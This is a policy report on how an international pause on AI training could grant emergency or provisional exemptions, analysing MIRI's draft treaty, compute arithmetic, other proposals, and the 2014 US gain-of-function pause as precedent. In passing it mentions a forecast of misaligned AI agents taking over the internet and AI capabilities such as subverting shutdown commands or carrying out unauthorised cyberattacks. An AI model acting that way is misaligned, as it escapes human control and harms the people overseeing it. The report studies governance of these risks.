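# Emergency and provisional approval of AI training under an international pause

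## Why a pause on AI training might need a fast route for exemptions

An international pause on AI training is an agreement among states to stop or cap the training of AI models above a set size or capability. No such agreement exists, but researchers have drafted several. Most of their effort has gone into the ban itself. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) observes that how to loosen or end a ban has had little attention. A narrower question is what should happen when somebody asks to train a large model during the pause and claims the request cannot wait for the next regular meeting.

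### What a pause would forbid

A modern AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well on a huge body of examples, in a process called a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines the term broadly to include both pre-training, the long first stage, and later stages such as fine-tuning, in which developers adjust an existing model for some purpose. Using a finished model to answer questions, or inference, does not count because it changes no parameters.

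The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, costing about $500,000 in total in 2025, would take roughly a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

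Their draft would ban new runs above 10^24 FLOP and require advance approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Further training of models that already existed when the agreement began would be capped at 10^23. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) starts from the same figure of 10^24 but would also ban possessing or using any system above it. Much AI work would continue under either text, so "pause" is a slightly misleading word for these caps.

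The cap is crude, as its advocates admit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats the FLOP count as an "initial filter" for models that may be dangerous. It also describes a dispute over whether to count only pre-training or later stages too. A repair to an existing model might therefore need special permission under one method of counting but not the other.

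An exemption, which some drafts call a carve-out, is permission for a named activity that the pause would otherwise forbid. Exemptions are useful because a limit based on the size of a training run applies to a large run for a narrow medical model as well as to one for a more powerful general model. Scher and colleagues therefore let their treaty's technical body authorise exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, among other things. There is also a political reason for exemptions. Finke argues that a state becomes more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little control over its own affairs, particularly in AI, where a government's view of the risks and benefits may change quickly.

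Some proposals do without exemptions. Miotti would let the parties revise the threshold, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency raise or lower the limit. But raising the limit is poorly suited to a single urgent case, because it loosens the rule for every developer. An exemption may also need a technical step to take effect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which could work by controlling access to chips or by building limits into the hardware. If the hardware enforces the pause, someone would have to unlock the machines before approved training could start.

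### The position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no international pause is in force, and the most prominent calls for restraint stop short of one. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to slow the improvement of its models, but added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable and proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving AI.

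According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, and has postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January. Anthropic set these limits for itself, so it can change them without an exemption procedure.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 23 September. The bill, which is not law, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and would commit the United States to seeking international agreements. The week the bill was unveiled, President Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

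The United States and China now have an official AI dialogue. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Washington has also proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system would fall far short of a joint limit on training.

### How long an ordinary decision takes

Many treaty bodies meet once a year. Miotti would likewise have the parties meet in Geneva at least annually to review the threshold. If exemptions could be granted only at an annual meeting, and requests were equally likely to arise on any day of the year, the wait would range from zero to twelve months and average six. For meetings T months apart, the average wait is T/2.

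Technical review lengthens the wait for a decision. If meetings are T months apart and experts need R months to examine an application before a vote, an application that arrives less than R months before one meeting has to wait for the following one. The average wait becomes T/2 + R months, and the longest T + R. With annual meetings and an illustrative review time of three months, the average is nine months and the longest is fifteen. If a meeting defers its decision, the applicant waits another year.

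In an emergency, the average wait matters less than the chance of getting an answer in time. If a request needs an answer within 30 days and the deciding body meets once a year, the chance that a meeting falls within that window is 30 in 365, or about 8 percent, even with no technical review. If the review takes longer than 30 days, there is no chance of an answer in time.

All this assumes that requests arrive at random. Outbreaks more or less do, but a developer who can see a need coming can file early, and one who doesn't has a weaker case for a fast decision. A treaty can also give a standing office the power to act between annual meetings, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft does.

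The average wait for an annual meeting is six months, which may be too long given how fast AI moves. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. In September Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. This forecast may well be wrong, but if the true timeline is anywhere near it, a threat could emerge and mature between one meeting and the next.

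### Four requests that might not wait

The most sympathetic request is for a defensive model. A state under a severe cyberattack, or facing a new epidemic, might ask to train a system that finds weaknesses in its networks or helps design a vaccine. This case is hypothetical, and neither Miotti nor Scher and colleagues provide for such an emergency run, although Scher and colleagues' exception for medical technology could cover part of it. Amodei argues that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse, but this does not mean the defender needs a new one. Models from before the pause would still exist under the institute's draft, and fine-tuning them within the ordinary limits might be enough.

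A second request would be to retrain a model to remove a dangerous flaw. Sanders and Casar want their new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. They do not say whether removal would involve a large training run, or what should happen if it could not wait, so the urgent version is again an illustration. Retraining becomes urgent only if users such as hospitals or power companies have come to depend on the model and cannot do without it. Otherwise, the developer could switch the model off. Miotti's emergency plans include this, by withdrawing customers' online access to a model. If the developer has already published the weights, retraining will not fix the copies that other people hold.

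A member might also seek an exemption when a state outside the agreement starts a large training run. Finke describes almost this situation, in which a non-signatory that was well behind acquires enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and begins to build the facilities. In that paper, this is a ground for *leaving* the agreement on four months' notice, and an exemption to match the outsider's run is an extension of the paper's proposal. The institute's draft instead provides for export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, force against outsiders. An exemption might keep a nervous state in the treaty when it would otherwise leave, but it would also allow that state to race, and the other members might reasonably ask for the same.

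Of the cases for a fast route, restarting a halted run has the clearest support in a source. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can pause a run when monitoring finds worrying capabilities or behaviour, and the run cannot resume until that body considers it safe. A run found to exceed the limits must also stop, and needs approval to resume. The draft does not treat either kind of restart as especially urgent, and there seems to be little reason to. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so a halt usually costs money and delays the work but does not destroy it. A restart would be more urgent if the run was itself a response to an emergency.

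### Emergency and provisional approval

An emergency approval is an exemption granted by a faster procedure because harm is expected before the ordinary decision could be made. A provisional approval is an exemption that takes effect on incomplete evidence and lasts only until a full review confirms or ends it. "Emergency" refers to the speed of the decision and "provisional" to its finality, though people often confuse them because quick decisions tend to rest on incomplete evidence.

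Emergency and provisional approval can each occur alone. If an outbreak makes a training run urgent and its safety file is already complete, officials could grant emergency approval in three days and never need to revisit it. Without any emergency, a regulator might grant provisional approval to a routine run for a medical model, letting it begin while the last tests are still under way. An applicant who asks for both at once needs to explain why the decision cannot wait and why partial evidence is good enough for now.

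Provisional approval is hard to reverse when the activity is AI training. A regulator can stop sales of a product by ending its provisional permit, but if it ends a provisional training permit after the run has finished, the model already exists. After a later review, the regulator can still forbid further training or use, though it cannot undo the run.

### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever decides an urgent request can wrongly refuse it when the emergency is real, or approve it when there is no emergency. If a real emergency is refused an exemption, the attack or epidemic continues without a tool that might have curbed it, and the refused state may decide that the treaty is not worth keeping. Approving a request without a real emergency produces an unnecessary model of the kind the pause was meant to prevent.

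A false claim can fall short of an outright lie. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how firms might escape the EU's AI Act by placing themselves inside its exemptions, for instance by structuring their work as scientific research. An emergency exemption would similarly tempt firms to describe commercial projects as defensive.

Wrongly granting an exemption may be the harder error to undo, because model weights can be copied. After a single leak or theft, no inspector can prove that every copy is gone. Scher and colleagues concede that where developers have openly released a model's weights, it is not feasible to stop people from using them. This is why they want to halt development before dangerous systems exist. Once a model can do catastrophic harm merely by running, governments have to police its use as well as new training, which is far more intrusive.

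Approving a training run may be irreversible, though not necessarily. If the weights never leave a secure building, deleting them could undo the training, and inspectors who watch a run from the start can stop it before it finishes. Refusing a run can also have irreversible effects if people die in an epidemic that the model could have helped fight. But a refusal still lets regulators reconsider the next week with better evidence.

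The two errors can be weighed by comparing expected harms. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, H the harm the new model would prevent if it is, and D the expected harm from the model's theft, misuse or loss of control. D is present whether or not the emergency is real, so approval makes sense only if p × H is greater than D. If D is a tenth of H, the claim has to be more than 10 percent likely to be true. If D exceeds H, even a certain emergency does not justify the run. Checking the applicant's claim improves the estimate of p but does not change D, which depends on how dangerous the model is and how well its owners guard it.

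Nobody has a reliable figure for D, and the members of a pause would not agree on one. Finke points out that states could join for different reasons, from fear of human extinction to worry about unemployment. Two such states could accept every fact in an application, including that there is an emergency, and still vote opposite ways.

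## A draft agreement that lets one official change the limits for thirty days

The treaty draft that Scher and colleagues published at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 includes a fast procedure for changing the limits. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They call their numbers guesses and expect negotiators to rewrite the text. A close reading can therefore show where a real treaty would need more care, but little about what governments would accept.

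The draft requires monitoring above 10^22 FLOP and bans new runs above 10^24 and further training of existing models above 10^23. Two bodies administer these limits. The Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, decides only by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General, whom the council appoints for four years and can recall. Any council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

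### The emergency clause

Normally the Director-General proposes a change to the technical rules and the council can veto it. But Article III.4(d)(i) lets the Director-General put a time-sensitive change into effect immediately if "inaction poses a security risk". This power covers the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor, and the boundaries of restricted research. A change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft calls these changes "emergency updates".

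The draft is less clear about whether anyone can stop a change during the thirty days. In their notes on Article III, Scher and colleagues write that the technical body's rapid decisions are subject to a veto by any council member. If so, the United States or China could strike down an emergency change immediately. But the emergency clause mentions the veto only for the period after day thirty. If the veto does not apply earlier, the council can only recall the Director-General, which requires both countries to agree. The clause also does not stop the Director-General from making the same change again on day 31.

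### Raising a limit or only lowering it

Taken literally, the clause lets the Director-General raise a limit, because it refers to "changes", which could go in either direction. A government under attack might argue that refusing it a defensive model is the kind of inaction that poses a security risk. Scher and colleagues also expect the technical body to adjust the thresholds "however merited".

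The rest of the draft suggests that any change would lower the limits. It raises the concern that better algorithms will make any fixed limit too generous. It cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut it by a factor of 7.2.

Suppose researchers found something comparable during the pause. A run of 10^24 FLOP could then produce a model that used to take 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. To keep the old level of protection, the Director-General would have to lower the limit to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP at once. The largest cluster allowed without monitoring would also have to shrink, from sixteen H100 chips to two, and the technical body would want to restrict follow-up research before it spread. The clause covers all three measures.

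In their commentary on amendments, Scher and colleagues describe the agreement as "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds or weaken provisions", because such changes need consensus on the council. This would be false for thirty days at a time if the Director-General could raise a limit alone. They also warn there about overzealous people imposing misguided restrictions. If they had meant the clause to allow increases, they would probably have warned about misguided increases too.

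A mistaken cut would also be easier to undo than a mistaken increase, which may leave behind a dangerous model.

The wording allows the official to loosen the limits as well as tighten them, but only tightening fits the draft's purpose. A real treaty could fix this by replacing "change" with "tighten". Even then, either country, including the one where the breakthrough happened, could still end an emergency tightening after thirty days by withholding its approval.

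### One defensive request, three routes

Suppose hackers are shutting down a country's power grid, and its government wants to train a model that finds and repairs the flaws they are exploiting. The country has joined the treaty but has no seat on the Executive Council. The government estimates that training will take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit. On 10,000 H100s working at 40 percent of their rated speed, the run would last just under nine days.

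| Route | What it could permit | Who can block it | Deadline for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption (Article IV.4) | The full run | The Director-General, by not deeming it safe; the United States or China, by veto | None |
| Inspectors' approval (Article IV.2) | A smaller run, below 10^24 FLOP | The technical body, if it gets too little access to the data; the US inspectors; the Chinese inspectors | None |
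| Temporary threshold change (Article III.4) | The full run, if the clause allows increases | The Director-General, by declining to act; the US or Chinese inspectors, who must still approve the run; probably either country, by veto | None, but a change takes effect at once |

The most obvious way to allow a cyber-defence model is to exempt it, but the Director-General would have to deem the run safe, because cyber-defence is not one of the activities that the draft names. The Director-General might reasonably hesitate, since a model that finds flaws in a grid's software can help an attacker as well as a defender. The draft also leaves unclear whether an exempted run needs the inspectors' approval. Article IV.2 requires that approval for every run above 10^22 FLOP, while Article IV.4 mentions only oversight by the technical body.

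Exemptions cover activities, so the technical body could grant some before any emergency. If it had already exempted vaccine design, for example, a new epidemic might need no further political decision. This is probably the quickest way to allow a large training run under the draft, but it helps only in emergencies that somebody foresaw.

The government could avoid asking for an exemption by shrinking the run below 10^24 FLOP. It would then have to submit its training code and data, and inspectors representing the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the facility. They would also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The government could not use a new training method until the technical body added it to the list.

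The training data may be the harder problem, because it could include a detailed account of the grid's weaknesses. The draft requires supervised, logged access and forbids inspectors from taking data away. But the technical body shares information about declared runs with Washington and Beijing. If the victim suspects that either government is behind the attack, it must ask that government for permission to defend itself and show it where the grid is vulnerable.

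A temporary threshold change would raise the limit for every member, though it looks like the fastest option. The inspectors would normally still have to approve each run, but if the Director-General also raised the 10^22 monitoring threshold, runs below the new figure would need neither a report nor an inspection. Under the permissive reading of the clause, one official could remove both the limit and the inspections for a month, which is another good reason to reject that reading. The council's approval would also come too late to matter, because by day thirty the defensive model would have existed for three weeks. The draft has no rule for models trained under a limit that later lapsed.

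The government's best option may be to adapt an older model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly available. Further training below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval and would take about 42 minutes on the same 10,000 chips. With the inspectors' approval, the government could use up to 10^23 FLOP, which would take seven hours. Whether this would be enough depends on the attack, but an applicant for a larger run ought to explain why a run within these limits would not be enough.

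The draft also makes an emergency exception to its rules on moving AI chips, which normally require fourteen days' notice and the technical body's approval. In an emergency, a government can move chips for safety or security reasons and notify the technical body as soon as practicable. The technical body then verifies the move.

The draft has a similar rule for what it calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage and military strikes against a project to build superintelligence. Sanctions and other measures ordinarily come first, but a government can skip them in an emergency, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The draft has no such exception for training, which makes sense because the emergency it is meant to address is a training run by someone else.

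### How much computing fits into thirty days

The size of a training run is the number of chips, multiplied by each chip's speed, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the time it takes. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second at the numerical precision the draft uses as its standard. Scher and colleagues call 50 percent utilisation realistic but optimistic, so 40 percent is a more cautious assumption. For a cluster of 100,000 chips:

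100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

At that rate, the cluster reaches the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. In thirty days it reaches about 10^26, a hundred times the limit. For comparison, MIRI cites an estimate that, as of 2025, developers had trained only about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with GPT-4.

Scher and colleagues' own table gives an even shorter time to the limit, a little under three hours. They assume 50 percent utilisation and a lower numerical precision, at which the chips run twice as fast.

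A thirty-day training run would stay below 10^24 FLOP only on a cluster of fewer than about 975 H100s. At the 2025 price in the draft, that many chips would cost roughly $30 million, which a government or large company could easily afford. An expiry date alone does little to limit the model that anyone with more chips could train.

An emergency permission therefore needs a cap in FLOP as well as an expiry date. With a cap of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the defensive run would end at the same size whether it took nine days on 10,000 chips or 21 hours on 100,000. The cap should cover all training under the permission, or the holder could do several runs that each reach it. The expiry date would still stop the holder from saving an unused permission until after the emergency.

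The draft already includes ways to enforce a cap. Developers must estimate a run's total FLOP in advance, and the technical body can ask for copies of the model during training. Inspectors may also measure a facility's power use and network traffic, or rerun part of the declared work to see whether the results match.

These checks have to be in place before training begins. Under the draft, a country has 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to respond to it in full. Scher and colleagues call this timeline aggressive, and it is aggressive by the standards of arms control. But a run on 100,000 chips would pass the limit before even the 24-hour deadline.

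### The version published with the book

Another version of MIRI's treaty has a larger council and no national vetoes. This version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It sets the same FLOP limits and gives the Director-General the same thirty-day power. The council's fifteen members are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others that the treaty's parties elect.

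This council first seeks consensus on keeping an emergency change in force. If it hasn't reached consensus after 24 hours, it decides by a majority of the members present and voting. That is quick for an international body, but in 24 hours 100,000 H100s could perform about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than it took to train DeepSeek-V3.

Exemptions are harder to get. Article IV of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft requires a two-thirds vote of the council, or ten of its fifteen members. The ten elected members could in principle grant an exemption over the objections of all five permanent members, including the United States and China. It is hard to imagine either country accepting this. In the November draft, Scher and colleagues gave the United States and China each a veto, arguing that an agreement is more responsive when fewer parties have to agree to a change. Two governments can probably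 decide faster than fifteen, but an applicant then needs both to approve.

If the emergency clause allows increases, the book version's voting rules also create an incentive to raise the limit for the whole world rather than exempt a single medical model. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six votes could extend an emergency change to the threshold, while the exemption would need ten.

The book version also includes approval by default. If the agency does not respond within 30 days to a report of a planned run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the run may go ahead. The agency can extend its review any number of times by giving notice, but the applicant's government may appeal against excessive delay. Only the review time can be extended this way.

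Approval by default would do little to help the government with the failing power grid. It does not apply to the full run, which is above 10^24, and a month is too long to wait for the smaller run. It mainly protects applicants from an agency that loses or ignores their paperwork, since a single notice prevents automatic approval.

The November draft has no such rule. Training cannot start until both countries' inspectors approve it in writing, so silence now amounts to refusal. This is the safer default for something as hard to undo as training, but it lets either country block an urgent run by doing nothing. A better emergency procedure might keep this default but require inspectors to reply within, say, 72 hours and give reasons for a refusal.

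### What other pause proposals offer

Miotti's compute-cap treaty includes a hotline between national leaders and emergency plans for halting dangerous AI, but no emergency plans for permitting urgent training. Developers could build systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP under safety regulations, and anything larger would be banned with no exemptions. A future international agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely, but a state in the middle of an epidemic could not realistically meet that test.

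PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants training runs above a certain size to need approval from an international agency. The agency would allow general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety "can be guaranteed". A system would count as more powerful if it had over 10^12 parameters, took over 10^25 FLOP to train, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities.

The proposal has no procedure for urgent requests. Urgency would not help an applicant meet the proposal's test either, because an emergency makes a model more useful but no safer. The pause does not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. A specialised vaccine model might therefore need no exemption, but a general model for cyber-defence probably would.

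The Existential Risk Observatory, which published the treaty review by Rebecca Scholefield and colleagues, instead recommends letting developers continue above a compute threshold under rigorous oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause their work if the risks became unacceptable. Developers would need an urgent exemption only after the institutes had ordered a pause. The Observatory's summary of its recommendations includes no fast way to lift a pause.

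Of these proposals, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could leave the least room for a defensive request. Sanders and Casar list no emergency exemption in their summary of the bill, which would ban much more than superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. One is the ability to automate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. A model that finds flaws in a power grid's software might well have the hacking trait, and the ban would then apply to it even after the general pause ended.

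During the pause, an applicant might also have nobody to apply to. Roll Call reports that the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would eventually require developers to submit plans before starting work and to get final approval before public release. But the pause would come first, so an early emergency could arise before a procedure existed for handling it. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that designs and builds better AI. A ban that narrow might permit a defensive model, provided it could not also speed up AI research.

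## Urgent exemptions from the US pause on risky virus research

None of these AI proposals has been tested with a real request. The closest precedent is the US government's decision in October 2014 to stop funding certain experiments on dangerous viruses, with a written exception for urgent work. About half of the affected projects eventually got an exemption.

Gain-of-function research includes experiments that give an organism a new or stronger ability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). The controversial kind makes a virus deadlier or more contagious, usually to learn how a pandemic might start and how to prepare for one.

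### What the pause covered

The U.S. Government (2014) announced the pause on 17 October, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories. It applied to influenza viruses and to the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. Agencies would release no new money for projects that could reasonably be expected to make these viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between mammals through the respiratory route. Scientists could keep testing natural strains.

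Part of the pause was voluntary. Work under government contracts stopped, but officials only asked scientists with existing grants, and those with no government funding, to stop. Officials planned to have a permanent policy in less than a year, but it took three years and two months.

A footnote allowed the head of a funding agency to exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The U.S. Government (2014) set out the steps in a list of questions and answers issued in November. A scientist first contacted the official in charge of the grant or contract. The agency's staff then considered whether the pause covered the experiment and, if it did, whether the work might be urgent enough. If they thought so, the request went to the head of the agency, who had to make any finding of urgent necessity in writing.

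The government promised to decide on exemptions "as expeditiously as possible" but set no deadline. It also gave exemptions no expiry date and did not require a review afterward.

### Ten exemptions, most of them early

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, supported most of the affected work. By November 2014 it had identified 18 projects that the pause might cover, but warned that the number could change. On 17 December, two months into the pause, scientists began to hear that they could resume. According to KRCU's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014), the NIH exempted seven studies: all five that used mice to study MERS, and two on flu. It had not yet refused anyone, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014).

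According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, gave the final figures in December 2017. He said the pause had stopped 21 studies and the NIH had eventually funded 10 of them through exemptions, but he did not explain why the total had risen from 18. Scientific American describes the 21 studies as proposed, while Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, summarising The New York Times, describes them as already under way. Newser's version fits better with the letters the NIH sent in 2014, which went to scientists with existing projects.

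If the first seven exemptions are among the ten, the NIH granted only three more in the following three years. If exemptions had become a standing loophole, the NIH would probably have granted more each year as applicants learned what to write.

The lack of early refusals is weaker evidence, because some scientists never applied for a waiver. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in the Netherlands whose bird flu experiments had helped start the controversy, received stop-work orders from the NIH but did not apply. He instead asked the government to define the worrying experiments more precisely so that the rest of the work could continue.

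### Why the MERS studies went ahead

By late 2014, MERS had made hundreds of people ill in the Middle East, and many had died. Researchers wanted to test vaccines and drugs in mice, but the virus does not make mice ill. In an NPR report carried by WFDD, the virologist Ralph Baric described trying to alter the virus so that it would make mice as sick as it makes people. The pause covered changes that made a virus more dangerous to *any* mammal, so it applied to this work as well as to experiments that might make bird flu contagious between people.

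The NIH seems to have granted the exemptions because of arguments about safety, though there was also a fair argument that the work was urgent, since the disease was already killing people and no one could say whether it would spread. At a public meeting the day before the exemptions, coronavirus researchers said their changes were unlikely to make the virus any worse for humans. This persuaded Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert and prominent critic of the bird flu experiments, who said it would be reasonable to end the pause on coronavirus work altogether. In its statement to NPR, the NIH gave the number of exemptions but didn't explain why the studies could not wait.

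Low risk is a good reason to let the mouse studies continue, but it has little to do with urgency. The pause was worded too broadly, and the emergency exception was the available way to correct that.

Much the same happened with flu surveillance, which the pause was not supposed to affect. KCUR (2014) reported that the NIH had told Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher in Memphis, to stop projects that included tracking circulating viruses. When Schultz-Cherry complained to the government's biosecurity advisers, one official pointed out that waivers were available.

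### The funder as judge

The NIH had chosen and funded these projects, so it had an obvious reason to judge them favorably when it decided which were too urgent to stop. Fouchier predicted that whatever numbers the government's risk assessment produced, "it will still be a judgment call by someone, somewhere", which makes it more important who decides.

In his defence, Collins said that the NIH had kept assessing such experiments case by case during the pause, and that scientists could do them safely and responsibly. The agency's staff also knew the experiments better than most outsiders could, and the written finding made one official answerable for each exemption. These are advantages when time is short, but they don't remove the conflict of interest.

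A project could also go ahead without an exemption if NIH staff decided that the pause did not cover it. The advocacy group U.S. Right to Know obtained emails from an informal committee of NIH scientists that made these decisions in 2016. According to the group's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, the members had concerns about a proposal for work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but relied on assumptions and let it through without deeper checks. This is a hostile account from a campaigning organisation, but the weakness it points to is real, whatever the merits of that project. An experiment judged to fall outside the pause needs no finding of urgency and is not counted as an exemption.

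### From exception to ordinary review

The NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* ended the pause on 19 December 2017. A framework from the Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department, replaced the pause. According to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, the funding agency and a department-level group would both review any project likely to create a more dangerous pandemic virus. The project had to meet eight criteria, including sound science, a capable laboratory and benefits that justified the risks.

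Collins called the change "just a way of regularizing the process". Case-by-case approval had been the exception for urgent work and was now the normal route for all research under the framework. The framework itself exempted surveillance, including collecting and sequencing viruses, from the review. Inglesby objected that a new strain is just as risky when it is made for surveillance.

Another criterion required applicants to show that no safer method would answer their question equally well. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long argued for stricter rules, pointed out that only the dangerous experiment can answer some questions, such as whether a particular natural strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets. An applicant could therefore always satisfy the criterion by asking a narrow enough question. A developer could do the same under an AI pause by describing a need so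 specifically that only one very large new model would meet it.

Moving the decision up to the department did not make it much more open. Its panel approved two bird flu projects at the laboratories in Wisconsin and the Netherlands that had set off the controversy in 2011. According to an article in the journal Science, excerpted in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*, officials publicised the approvals only after Science had reported them, and did not release the risk reviews.

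### The 2025 suspension and the policy of 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function". Fourteen months later, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set lasting rules and replaced a 2024 policy. The suspension continues until agencies have issued their own guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and set up the new review system.

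This pause has been much harder to get out of than the one in 2014, when the mouse researchers waited two months for an exemption. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 were to stay suspended under the new policy. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The 2026 policy bans funding for dangerous gain-of-function research outright. If a project is only potentially dangerous, a single independent board must review it to confirm that it falls outside the ban. The board should finish within 90 days where practicable. The head of an agency can request a faster review after consulting the White House science director and the national security adviser. To qualify, the research must have expected benefits that exceed its risks. It must also be either critical to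 national security or both a direct result of a declared public health or agricultural emergency and necessary for the response.

Under the 2014 footnote, an urgent project could go ahead even though the pause covered it. Urgency now only gets a project a quicker answer, with no set deadline, and the board must still find that the ban does not apply. This should make the emergency route less tempting to abuse. But the definition of dangerous research is flexible, because reviewers should weigh a project's value for developing vaccines and treatments against its possible harm. In an epidemic, a project might therefore fall outside the ban because it is useful. Lipsitch thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice.

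Requiring a declared emergency is a clear improvement on the 2014 rules, because the declaration is public and a laboratory cannot make it for itself. US emergency approval of medicines depends on a similar declaration. Exemptions on national security grounds do not require one.

The board also addresses some of the criticism of the NIH. It will report publicly each year on its recommendations, and it can audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists state that their work is not potentially dangerous, the kind of decision that escaped scrutiny in 2016. But its independence is limited, because the funding agencies set it up and don't have to follow its recommendations.

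### What carries over to AI training

The early rush of exemptions would probably happen again, because a limit in FLOP is at least as blunt as a rule about any mammal. If the developers of harmless medical or scientific models had to claim an emergency, officials would get used to finding urgency where there was none, and a later applicant with a dangerous model could cite those decisions. A pause should have a separate, quick procedure for correcting its scope. The exemptions for whole activities in the draft by Scher and colleagues could make some of these corrections before the pause began.

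Separating the decision-maker from the sponsor matters for AI too, but would be harder to arrange. A government that wanted a defensive model might fund it, declare the emergency and sit on the body that decides. Under the same draft, the United States and China could each veto the other's request, so at least one deciding government would have no stake in the project's success. But it might benefit if the project failed, a conflict of interest the NIH never had.

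The NIH's pause was also unusually easy to run because the agency funded the work. It knew where the work was being done and could stop it by writing to the scientists in charge of 18 projects. An AI pause would have to bind companies that spend their own money, and some of them might hide what they were doing. The 2014 pause let privately funded researchers decide for themselves whether to stop, though Lipsitch wanted it to cover them too.

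Scientists who could not get an exemption could also look for funding abroad. Fouchier said in NPR's *Debate over bird flu research moratorium flares up again* (2016) that if the Americans would not support the experiments, some other funder would. An international pause would be meant to remove that option. Applicants who were refused could not turn to another country, as those refused by the NIH could, so they would probably fight the refusal harder.

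The NIH did not have to convince a foreign government that its exemptions were justified, and its parent department could keep its later risk reviews private. Parties to a treaty would want to see the evidence before letting a rival train a powerful model, and examining it would take time. Even without foreign review, the NIH took up to two months over its first seven exemptions, whereas the defensive model for the failing power grid would need only nine days of training.

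## Emergency exemptions under the ozone treaty

Since the 1990s, governments have requested urgent exemptions under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out substances that damage the ozone layer. A country that still needs a banned substance normally has to get permission at the annual meeting of the treaty's members, called parties. In an emergency, it can use one of two faster routes, each limited to 20 tonnes.

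### From nomination to decision

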